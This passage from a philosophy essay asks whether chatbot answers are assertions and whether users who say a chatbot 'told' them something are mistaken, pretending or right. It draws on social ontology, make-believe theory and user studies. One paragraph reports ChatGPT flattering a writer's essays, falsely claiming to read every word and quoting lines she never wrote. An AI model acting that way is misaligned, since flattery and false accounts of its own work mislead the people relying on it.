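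If Grice's approach is right, assertion may be more like a recession, which can happen even if nobody has the concept of one. For a pharmacist to assert something to a customer, Grice requires her to have intentions about what the customer will believe and recognise, but not about assertion itself. People presumably told one another things long before they had a word for it.

Thomasson could answer that a community doesn't have to put its rules into words. Its members may treat some things as money and refuse others, and early speakers may likewise have treated statements differently from questions. But we still need a reason to think this treatment *made* their utterances statements, and wasn't just a response to what the speakers meant. Step 1 of the argument assumes that it did. Anyone who accepts Grice's approach will reject that step, so the argument can't be used to refute him.

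### What people do and what they say they do

Guala (2010) argues in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* that people can be wrong even about money. Vooys and Dick, in *Money and Mental Contents*, describe Guala's dispute with Searle as a disagreement over whether money is whatever people believe to be money or whatever acts like money.

Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018) explain in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* that Guala thinks money consists of what people do and expect others to do, such as taking certain pieces of paper as payment. The fact that the central bank issued a note is a useful sign that other people will take it too. On this view, someone who thinks being issued by the central bank *makes* the note money has confused the sign with the institution.

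In experiments for *Money on My Mind* (2025), participants gave social properties, such as being a medium of exchange, more weight than physical ones, such as having a serial number. Yet they sometimes still classified defunct currency, which shops no longer accept, as money. On Guala's view, they were wrong and would be wrong even if everybody agreed with them.

If assertion works the same way, we should watch what users do with the "Yes". One user may say that the chatbot only predicts text, but repeat the answer to his sister on its authority and demand a correction if it turns out false. Another may say that the chatbot "told" him the drug was safe, but never rely on its answers without asking a pharmacist. Guala's approach suggests that the first user is closer to treating the output as an assertion, whatever either would say in a survey.

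But users' behaviour may be only part of the practice. As with Lewis's definition of convention, we would still have to decide whether the chatbot takes part in the practice, like a trader with expectations and reasons, or is only used in it, like a banknote.

Mäkelä and colleagues defend a more modest version of Searle's claim. People must be able to recognise their own currency and know roughly what it is for, but they can be largely ignorant or mistaken about what money is in the social scientist's sense. If the same is true of assertion, speakers can recognise assertions in ordinary life but may have no good theory of them. That ability may not extend to chatbot outputs, because speakers acquired it by talking to people.

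People may also follow a different rule from the one they profess. Sally Haslanger calls the concept people openly endorse the "manifest" concept and the one that guides their practice the "operative" concept. One of her examples is being tardy at school. Suppose pupils are officially tardy if they arrive after 8:30, but a teacher marks them tardy only if they arrive after she has sent in the attendance sheet, usually at 8:40. A pupil who arrives at 8:35, before the sheet has gone in, is tardy by the manifest concept but not by the operative one.

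A survey could easily identify the wrong concept of assertion. Most participants might agree that only a being with a mind can tell anyone anything, yet in daily life treat what a chatbot tells them just like what a colleague tells them. In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger objects to treating native speakers' intuitions as decisive about what social terms refer to. On her approach, how participants treat chatbots in daily life could show more about what they mean by "tell" than the principle they endorse.

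It isn't obvious, however, that the operative concept should take priority. *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept* (Diaz-Leon 2012) discusses a similar dispute about race. Social constructionists hold that "race" refers to a social kind, while error theorists hold that it refers to nothing. If people said that telling requires a mind but treated mindless chatbots as telling them things, a constructionist could conclude that telling had never required a mind. An error theorist could conclude from the same behaviour that people were applying their concept to something it doesn't fit.

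### Forged banknotes

Even if Thomasson is right about money, and assertion is like money, users can still be wrong about whether a chatbot's outputs are assertions, just as people who agree on what makes a banknote genuine can still accept a forgery.

*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* explains the philosopher Brian Epstein's distinction between anchors and grounds. Collective acceptance *anchors* the rule that bills from the Bureau are money. The fact that a particular bill came from the Bureau *grounds* the fact that it is money. People can change the rule by accepting a different one, but they can't change where a bill came from.

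In 1925 the Portuguese swindler Artur Alves Reis used forged contracts to get Waterlow & Sons, the London firm that printed notes for the Bank of Portugal, to print 500-escudo notes for him as well. The notes looked genuine, and people took them for months. By the rule that everybody accepted, they were all mistaken. The case is less clear on Guala's view, since the notes did buy things while people were willing to take them.

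Whether the chatbot's "Yes" could be a forgery of this kind depends on which conditions people accept for assertion. If a plain answer to a serious question is enough, as step 2 has it, users have almost no room for error, because anyone can see that the "Yes" is a plain answer. But few people would say that a parrot that squawked "Yes" at the right moment had told them so. Like the case of the sleep-talker, this suggests that people care where the words came from, just as they do with banknotes. The condition they accept may be closer to "somebody who understood the question meant to answer it", and users can't see whether a chatbot meets that condition.

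The comparison is imperfect because people who took Alves Reis's notes didn't know where they came from, while chatbot users know that their answers come from a program. If users are mistaken, they are mistaken about what the program is like. They would then resemble people who know which bank issued a note but wrongly believe that it had the right to issue money.

Researchers could find out how much depends on such beliefs. They could ask participants who say that the chatbot told the user the drug was safe to suppose that it understood nothing and had no aim of informing anyone. Some would presumably answer that it then hadn't really told him anything, so their original verdict was only as reliable as their guess about the chatbot. Others would say that it had told him anyway. If nearly everyone said this, and also denied that the parrot had told anyone anything, it would be much harder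 to maintain that users were mistaking the chatbot's outputs for assertions. Critics would then have to say which accepted condition for assertion the "Yes" fails to meet.

### Deferring to experts

Many of our classifications are provisional because we expect somebody else to know better. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man with arthritis in his joints believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the man accepts that he was wrong rather than replying that he uses the word differently.

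Chatbot users probably defer like this about how chatbots work. Someone who thinks that a chatbot understands his questions may change his mind if computer scientists explain why it doesn't. If he also thinks that telling requires understanding, he should then take back his claim that the chatbot told him something. People seem much less likely to defer about what telling is, since a patient wouldn't normally ask a linguist whether the pharmacist told him that the drug was safe.

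To test whether users defer to experts, researchers could tell some participants that computer scientists had found that chatbots understand nothing, and others that philosophers had concluded that only beings with a reputation to lose can tell people things. If the first claim changed many answers and the second changed few, that would suggest that users defer to experts about chatbots but not about what counts as telling. Because both findings would be invented, the researchers would have to tell participants so afterwards. They should also ask participants to explain their answers, because some people will repeat whatever an expert says without being persuaded.

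If users do defer to experts about chatbots, the 80% who say in a survey that the chatbot told the user something may think so only on the condition that the experts don't disagree. At present the experts disagree with one another about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so users who wait for their verdict may wait a long time and still end up wrong. Thomasson points out that people who accept whatever the experts eventually say about the nature of gold can be mistaken, because the experts can be. Experts can also be mistaken about what goes on inside a chatbot, even if the rules for assertion, like money, depend more on what a community accepts.

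### When a mistake becomes the rule

Cowry shells are no longer money in most places where they used to be, although the shells have not changed. Thomasson states her principles in the present tense because something has an institutional status only while people continue to accept the rule behind it. If assertion is similar, people who are now wrong about chatbots could later be right because the practice has changed.

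Such a change wouldn't apply to the past. If people switch from shells to gold, the shells were still money before the switch, and later generations can be wrong about that. Similarly, if a new convention made chatbots' answers assertions in 2036, it wouldn't turn an answer from 2026 into an assertion.

Sometimes a community changes its rules deliberately. In 2000 the United States passed a law that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones in most transactions. Legislators knew that clicking a button wasn't writing one's name, and decided that it should count anyway. The British Parliament could likewise create a form of common-law marriage, but until it does, couples who think they already have one are wrong, no matter how many of them there are.

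No authority decides what counts as telling in everyday life. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deliberately reform a concept. Some follow Cappelen in thinking this is impossible, or possible only in a very restricted sense, while others are enthusiastic about it. But practices also change without anyone planning it, and from the outside such a change may look just like the spread of an error.

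Suppose that 50% of people in 2026 and 90% in 2036 say that a chatbot told the user the drug was safe. Either of two changes could explain the rise. More people may have come to believe, falsely, that chatbots understand and mean what they write. Or people may have learned that chatbots do neither, but have come to treat their answers as statements that the company must correct and, if necessary, pay for.

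The follow-up suggested for surveys of uptake, in which participants learn how the program works and then answer again, could help tell these histories apart. If the figure fell from 90% to 40%, the verdict had mostly rested on a mistake. If it fell only to 85%, most of the verdict did not depend on that mistake, and the practice might well have changed. The response to false answers would also matter. If users regularly demanded corrections and somebody regularly provided them, knowing that users expected it, people would have extended to chatbots an important part of the practice of asserting. If nobody ever answered for what chatbots said, the 85% might only be using "tell" loosely, as they do when they say that a clock tells the time.

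An error can also gradually turn into a new practice. When the Bank of Portugal discovered Alves Reis's fraud, it withdrew all 500-escudo notes of that design and exchanged them, including unauthorised ones that people had accepted in good faith. The bank chose to honour the notes knowing that many of them were not genuine, however many people had believed they were. Similarly, if a company publicly promised to stand behind its chatbot's answers, users could rely on those answers without holding false beliefs about the program.

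A community can agree to hold somebody responsible for a chatbot's answers, but it can't give the chatbot beliefs by agreeing that it has them, just as calling whales fish didn't give them gills. If assertion as we now understand it requires beliefs, a new convention of calling chatbot outputs "assertions" would apply the word to a different act.

Thomasson's example of a word that came to cover different things is "knickers", which once meant men's loose breeches, gathered at the knee. The garment then developed in two directions, one towards sportswear and women's fashion, the other towards women's underwear. "Tell" could change in the same way. People might say that both pharmacists and chatbots tell them things, but expect only the pharmacists to mean it. They would be right to say that a chatbot told them a drug was safe, but in a sense of "told" that doesn't imply it did what a pharmacist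 does.

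## Are users in fact mistaken, or are they pretending?

Even if a whole community could be wrong about chatbots, it doesn't follow that anybody is. A critic who thinks that users are wrong has to say what they believe and why it is false. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Nothing is an assertion unless its speaker meets certain conditions, such as having intentions.
2. Chatbots don't meet these conditions.
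3. Users believe that chatbots assert things.
4. So users are mistaken.

Philosophers call this kind of view an *error theory*, a name from ethics, where J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that when we make moral judgements we claim an objective authority that nothing has. An error theorist about chatbots can accept a survey in which 80% of users say that the chatbot told them the drug was safe. He needs a result like that, because without it he has no evidence that users hold the belief he considers false. He rejects only the bridge principle, on which users' opinion would settle whether the chatbot made an assertion.

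Most of the dispute about chatbots concerns what assertion requires and whether chatbots meet those requirements. The philosopher Fintan Mallory instead asks whether users have the belief that the error theorist attributes to them.

### From ELIZA to stochastic parrots

People have said that chatbot users are mistaken for almost as long as there have been chatbots. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that, in the role of "DOCTOR", parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by repeating what people typed or asking them to say more about it. In a passage from 1976 that Mallory quotes, Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even a brief encounter with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

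Emily Bender and colleagues made a similar claim about language models in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, Bender and colleagues say that people are predisposed to find meaning and intent in text, whether or not there is any. They call the comprehension of a model's output "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

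But people can experience an illusion without believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Users may likewise have a strong impression that somebody is telling them something without believing that anyone is. Bender and colleagues would then be right about the impression, but the error theorist would be wrong about what users believe. Researchers could easily mistake the impression for a belief in a survey, since participants who say that the chatbot "told" them something may only be reporting how it felt.

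The same diagnosis supports a more cautious argument, which leaves open whether users are wrong. A user responds only to the fluent text, so the "Yes" would strike him as an answer from somebody whether or not there was a speaker behind it. His response is therefore no guide to whether there is one. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is strongest if users are like those in the earlier calculation who could hardly tell the systems apart. But debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false. If a man believes it is raining because of a barometer that has been stuck on "Rain" for years, he has no good reason for his belief, but it may still be raining.

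The debunking argument also assumes that users' responses are supposed to track a fact about the speaker. But if an utterance's force depends on the audience, users' responses help make the "Yes" an assertion, just as people's admiration helps make a hat fashionable.

A debunker's argument must also not discredit people's responses to human writing. Readers respond to a fluent letter from a pharmacist as they do to a chatbot's answer, and nobody thinks the pharmacist's customers are under an illusion. The debunker can reply that the habit of assuming there is a speaker has proved reliable for letters but not for chatbots.

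### Make-believe with props

Mallory denies that users are generally deluded, though he concedes more to the error theorist than he has to. He thinks that, on nearly all the main theories of what gives words their meaning, the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless as well as not being assertions.

He says a theory of chatbot speech must fit how people actually engage with chatbots, rather than how philosophers' theories say they should, and must explain how people learn from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has in some sense acquired knowledge, which would be hard to understand if they had treated the answer as noise.

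Mallory finds a theory that meets both requirements in Kendall Walton's work on fiction. For Walton, something is fictional if the players of a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, they should imagine that anyone who steps on the carpet gets burnt. The carpet is a *prop*, an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, even though nobody grew the banana to represent one. Walton even considers cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story, which people could enjoy although nobody wrote it.

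People sometimes play such games to learn or communicate something about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot gets his listeners to imagine Italy as a boot so that they know where the town is. Walton calls this "prop-oriented" make-believe, and Mallory thinks people often do it with chatbots. The "Yes" on the screen is a prop, and the user should imagine that a character has told him that the drug is safe with alcohol. The character is not the software, just as Hamlet is not the actor who plays him. If the user then tells his wife, "The chatbot says it's safe", what he says is literally false on this view, but she will take him to be talking about the drug, not the game.

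Mallory interprets the story of ELIZA in the same way. If the secretary had thought that DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would presumably have believed she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, which was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He finds it more plausible that she knew what the program was and wanted privacy while typing about personal matters. A theatregoer can cry when a character dies without believing that anybody has died. Mallory admits, though, that unlike Weizenbaum, he did not witness the episode.

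The story fits other explanations too. People like to be alone when they write in a diary, and most of them neither believe nor imagine that the diary is listening.

Mallory then argues more generally that either people believe they are dealing with agents, which would be a mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or they only make-believe it. All else being equal, he says, make-believe is more plausible. But these are not the only possibilities, and "delusion" makes the error theory sound less plausible than it is. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Uwe Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that people may express when they call a chatbot conscious. One is the belief of a newcomer who knows little about AI, naturally concludes from a humanlike conversation that the chatbot is conscious, and changes his mind when he learns more. This is a mistake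 but not a delusion, and millions of people making it would be no stranger than the widespread mistaken belief in common-law marriage.

Peters also lists acceptance, which is distinct from both belief and make-believe. People *accept* a claim, in the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's sense, when they use it as a premise without judging it to be true, as scientists do with Newton's mechanics when it is accurate enough. Some users may instead treat the "Yes" as a reading, like the temperature on a thermometer, without imagining a speaker.

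### How to tell pretence from belief

What Mallory says about the secretary suggests a test. Beliefs and imaginings differ in how they connect with a person's other attitudes and with what she does. She can consistently imagine that the machine is intelligent and believe that it isn't, but she can't consistently believe both. A belief that it is intelligent should also affect what she expects, what she worries about and what she would do at closing time. For the user who asked about the drug, the test might work like this:

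| | He believes that the chatbot told him | He is making believe | He treats the "Yes" as a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| His doctor asks whether anyone has told him that he can drink | "Yes, the chatbot did" | "No, but I asked a chatbot" | "No, but I looked it up" |
| The answer turns out to be false | He feels that the chatbot misled him | He may scold the character, but he complains to the company | He thinks that the product is faulty |
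| He learns that the program intended nothing | He takes back "told" or defends it | He already assumed so | It makes no difference to him |

Evidence could count against fictionalism. If most patients told their doctor that the chatbot had told them they could drink, and insisted that they meant it, make-believe could hardly be the norm. The doctor's question is useful because it interrupts any pretence. Stuart and Kneer offered participants the word "knew" in scare quotes in their story about a robot, which does this much less well.

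A fictionalist might reply that pretending needn't be conscious, and that users show it by acting *as if* the chatbot had told them something. But people who believe it did act that way too. Unless the fictionalist names a situation where pretenders and believers would behave differently, no evidence could count against the claim that users are pretending.

A user who reads the "Yes" and drinks a glass of wine may still be pretending that the chatbot told him something. Drinking the wine may seem to show that he isn't pretending, since children who make mud pies don't eat them. But it shows at most that he believes the drug is safe, and he may not believe that *the chatbot told him so*. Similarly, someone who finds Crotone by picturing Italy as a boot forms a real belief about where the town is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory can therefore say that the user gets a real belief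 about the drug by pretending that the chatbot is a speaker.

The user may not have a firm belief about the drug. If his guests are arriving and he has no time to call a pharmacist, he may accept that it is safe, have one small glass and watch for symptoms. So even when his health is at stake, how he acts on the answer doesn't show whether he thinks the chatbot asserted anything.

### Users who play and users who worry

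Some evidence comes from people who openly play with chatbots. Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, studied users of character.ai, a platform where people talk to invented or borrowed characters such as "Pizza Delivery Guy" or Pip from *Great Expectations*. From June to August 2024, she followed the platform's Reddit forum without announcing herself and analysed posts that drew a lot of attention.

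Many of these users sound like players of a game. They complain that bad responses ruin the immersion, that an evil character suddenly develops a conscience, or that a bot misdescribes the character it is playing. One says he closes the tab out of second-hand embarrassment. These users distinguish the character from the bot playing it, much as an audience distinguishes Hamlet from a bad actor playing him.

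But when the performance is poor, users often blame the bot. They write that it "forgets" which character it is playing or fails to grasp the context, and Bell concludes that they attribute human agency to the technology. This counts somewhat against fictionalism, because they write these complaints to other people, outside the game. But people also say that their phone has forgotten a password. Bell found that other users blamed the character's creator or the platform's developers.

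A few users feared they had been talking to real people, although a notice under every chat said everything the characters said was made up. One sent the same message to the same character from several phones and concluded from the replies that no person was writing them. This looks like belief, or at least real doubt, since people don't run tests to find out what they are only imagining. But these users suspected that a human being was typing, whereas the mistake error theorists have in mind is thinking that a program makes assertions. The users' alarm even gives Mallory some support. One of them had been sharing role-playing fantasies, and seems to have felt free to do so because he thought no real person was reading them.

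It would be risky to generalize much from Bell's posts to people who ask chatbots about drugs, because role play is a large part of what character.ai is for and her method can't measure how common each attitude is. The platform has since replaced its notice with one telling users to treat everything a chatbot says as fiction, which is almost an official rule of make-believe. General chatbots, by contrast, usually come with a warning that they can make mistakes, which publishers don't put on novels.

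Users of general chatbots sometimes object as if somebody had lied to them. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation, published by Amanda Guinzburg in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised her work extravagantly. When she asked whether it was reading the essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. She pointed this out and kept questioning it. Readers of fiction may be angry with a character who lies to another character, but they don't normally accuse him of lying to *them*. Even so, Guinzburg may have kept asking partly to see what the program would do next.

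Some people clearly aren't pretending. Mallory himself mentions the controversy over LaMDA, which began in 2022 when a Google engineer publicly claimed that the program was sentient. He lost his job over it. Peters describes a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. He had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot promised to save the planet. Peters infers that he thought it could understand his offer and make a promise, which is a speech act, like an assertion.

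Mallory can accept all these cases, because he claims only that delusion is neither necessary nor the norm. Testing that claim requires knowing how common each attitude is. Peters cites surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, but he warns that some may have given the answer they thought was expected. He compares them to Americans who told pollsters that Barack Obama might be the Antichrist. Some researchers think those Americans were only showing which side they were on, and Peters adds that they didn't panic, as believers presumably would. This test of behavior is much the same as Mallory's, but Peters says that studies of whether people think AI is conscious have relied entirely on what participants say.

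### Calculators and companions

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts language models in the same category as pocket calculators. Mallory does say that using a calculator involves make-believe. On his view, a calculator produces mere marks, and we imagine that they are numerals and that the calculator is answering our questions. He sees a chatbot as just a more convincing prop. Williams and Bayne reply that language models are closer than calculators to human speakers "not just in appearance, but in substance".

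They seem to be right about the difference, but it doesn't refute what Mallory says about users. People could be pretending with both calculators and chatbots, even if chatbots have more of what a speaker needs. The objection counts against his further claim that the chatbot's ability to speak is *merely* fictional, which doesn't follow from users' pretending. Two actors who play a married couple may really be married. Likewise, a user could make believe that a chatbot is telling him something when, unknown to him, it really is. So if a survey found that all users were pretending, it would show that they aren't mistaken, but not that the "Yes" isn't an assertion.

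Williams and Bayne also object to Mallory's comparison between chatbots and scientific models, which some philosophers treat as games of make-believe. They say that if all scientific theories are fictions in this sense, the distinction between literal and merely fictional asserters "loses its grip". Mallory could answer that physicists know there are no frictionless planes, whereas nobody thinks of a pharmacist's answer as a useful idealisation.

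Other critics ask whether it would be reassuring to learn that users are only pretending. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) think that the make-believe account offers insights into chatbots that seem to respond to their users' emotions, but doesn't resolve worries about dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Even if their romances were make-believe, many users of the companion chatbot Replika felt real grief when the company behind it removed erotic role play in 2023. Similarly, a man who pretends that a chatbot is a pharmacist can still fall ill from a drug it recommends.

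Companies can also make it unclear whether users are supposed to be pretending. Peters notes that Replika's owners advertise a companion that cares, while a separate page on their website says it is not sentient. Someone who sees only the advertisement may not know that the caring is pretend.

### Right about the meaning, wrong about the force

Mallory needs make-believe partly because he thinks chatbot outputs mean nothing. Stone and Stojnić argue that this is a mistake about language in general. On their view, linguistic conventions and the words' history give words their ordinary meaning, whatever the speaker intends. If someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, he has said something false about rats, not something meaningless.

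They also imagine a doctor who means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say the nurse was under an illusion of meaning. The nurse was right about what the sentence meant, but wrong to think the doctor meant the patient should have a test.

A user who reads the chatbot's "Yes" may be in a similar position. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the "Yes" does mean that the drug is safe with alcohol, so he doesn't need to pretend that it does. The error theory and fictionalism then apply only to the output's force, so they cover less than their defenders thought.

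Stone and Stojnić point out that we can treat a chess program's outputs as moves, although the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. They use this comparison only to explain meaning, but it might extend to assertion. A program that castles really does castle, and its opponent is neither deceived nor pretending. If a program can castle without intending to, perhaps it can also assert something without intending to. An error theorist can answer that castling requires no intention under the rules of chess, while philosophers disagree about whether assertion requires one. The comparison still shows that a program without intentions can make some of the kinds of moves that people make.

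### Mistaken but not to blame

An error theorist needn't think that users are foolish. Peters applies an idea from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who calls an irrational belief *epistemically innocent* if it brings the believer a significant epistemic benefit, such as keeping him curious or able to learn, and if he couldn't get the same benefit from any less irrational belief available to him.

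Peters thinks some users can be excused for believing that chatbots are conscious. A newcomer may be unable to conceive of something talking so well without being conscious, and the belief may give him the confidence to explore the technology. Lonely or bereaved users may also be excused if the belief helps them hold on to a sense of who they are. Peters doesn't excuse people who know how chatbots work but cling to the belief because it is entertaining or profitable.

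A false belief that the chatbot *told* him the drug was safe would be harder to excuse in this way. The belief may help the user ask follow-up questions and remember where he got his information, but he could do both while thinking of the chatbot as an elaborate reference book. He still wouldn't automatically be to blame, because according to Peters, blame also requires failing in an obligation, such as the obligation to look for evidence, without an excuse.

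Peters calls beliefs that chatbots are conscious irrational, and can rely on wide agreement among experts that there is little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. There is no similar agreement about whether chatbots make assertions, because philosophers disagree about what assertion requires.

### What an error theorist owes

Williams and Bayne complain that critics of the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, including Butlin and Viebahn, haven't explained why it seems true. Fluent text and old habits may well explain that. But an error theorist also has to explain why users are wrong, which is hard to do without assuming a particular theory of assertion. If the error theorist says that users overlook the chatbot's lack of intentions, opponents can reply that this lack doesn't matter. On an audience theory, for instance, a chatbot doesn't need intentions to assert something.

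He would do better to start from facts that both sides accept. Guinzburg didn't need a theory of reading to find out that ChatGPT hadn't read her essay, because the lines it quoted weren't in it. The follow-up suggested for surveys of uptake also relies on such facts. Users answer again after an explanation of how the program works, and if they then say that the program hadn't really told them anything, their first answers were wrong by their own standards.

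Suppose 900 out of 1,000 users say the chatbot told them the drug was safe, and 600 of them take this back after the explanation. The error theorist can say that these 600 had been relying on false beliefs about the program. The other 300 are harder for him to explain. If they are pretending, they aren't making a mistake. If they mean it, he can say that they misunderstand what telling is. But then he is relying on his own theory again, and he has to answer Thomasson's argument that a community can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts. Or perhaps they are only exaggerating, as Williams and Bayne's idea of proto-assertion would suggest.

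Even the 600 might have changed their minds for a bad reason. Telling participants that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" strongly encourages them to withdraw the claim that it told anyone anything. Researchers could check for this by giving other participants an equally deflating account of the pharmacist, in which cells in her brain fire and her mouth produces a sentence she once memorised from a leaflet. If many of them also withdrew the claim that *she* had told the customer anything, the withdrawals in the chatbot group would be poor evidence that those users had been mistaken.
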